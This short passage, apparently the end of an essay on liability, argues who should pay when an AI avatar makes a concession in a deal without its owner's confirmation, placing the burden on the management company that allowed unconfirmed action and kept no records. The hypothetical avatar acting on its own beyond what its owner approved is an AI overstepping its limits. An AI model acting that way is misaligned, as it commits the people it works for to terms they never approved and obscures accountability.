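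When a decision cannot wait, the management company should answer for letting the system act without confirmation. It should also bear the loss if it failed to keep the records that would have shown who was at fault. In any case, it should compensate the buyer first and recover the money from Ben or the software company later, because the buyer cannot investigate the software himself. Ana owes the buyer nothing, though she may well want the record to show that her avatar, not she, made the concession.
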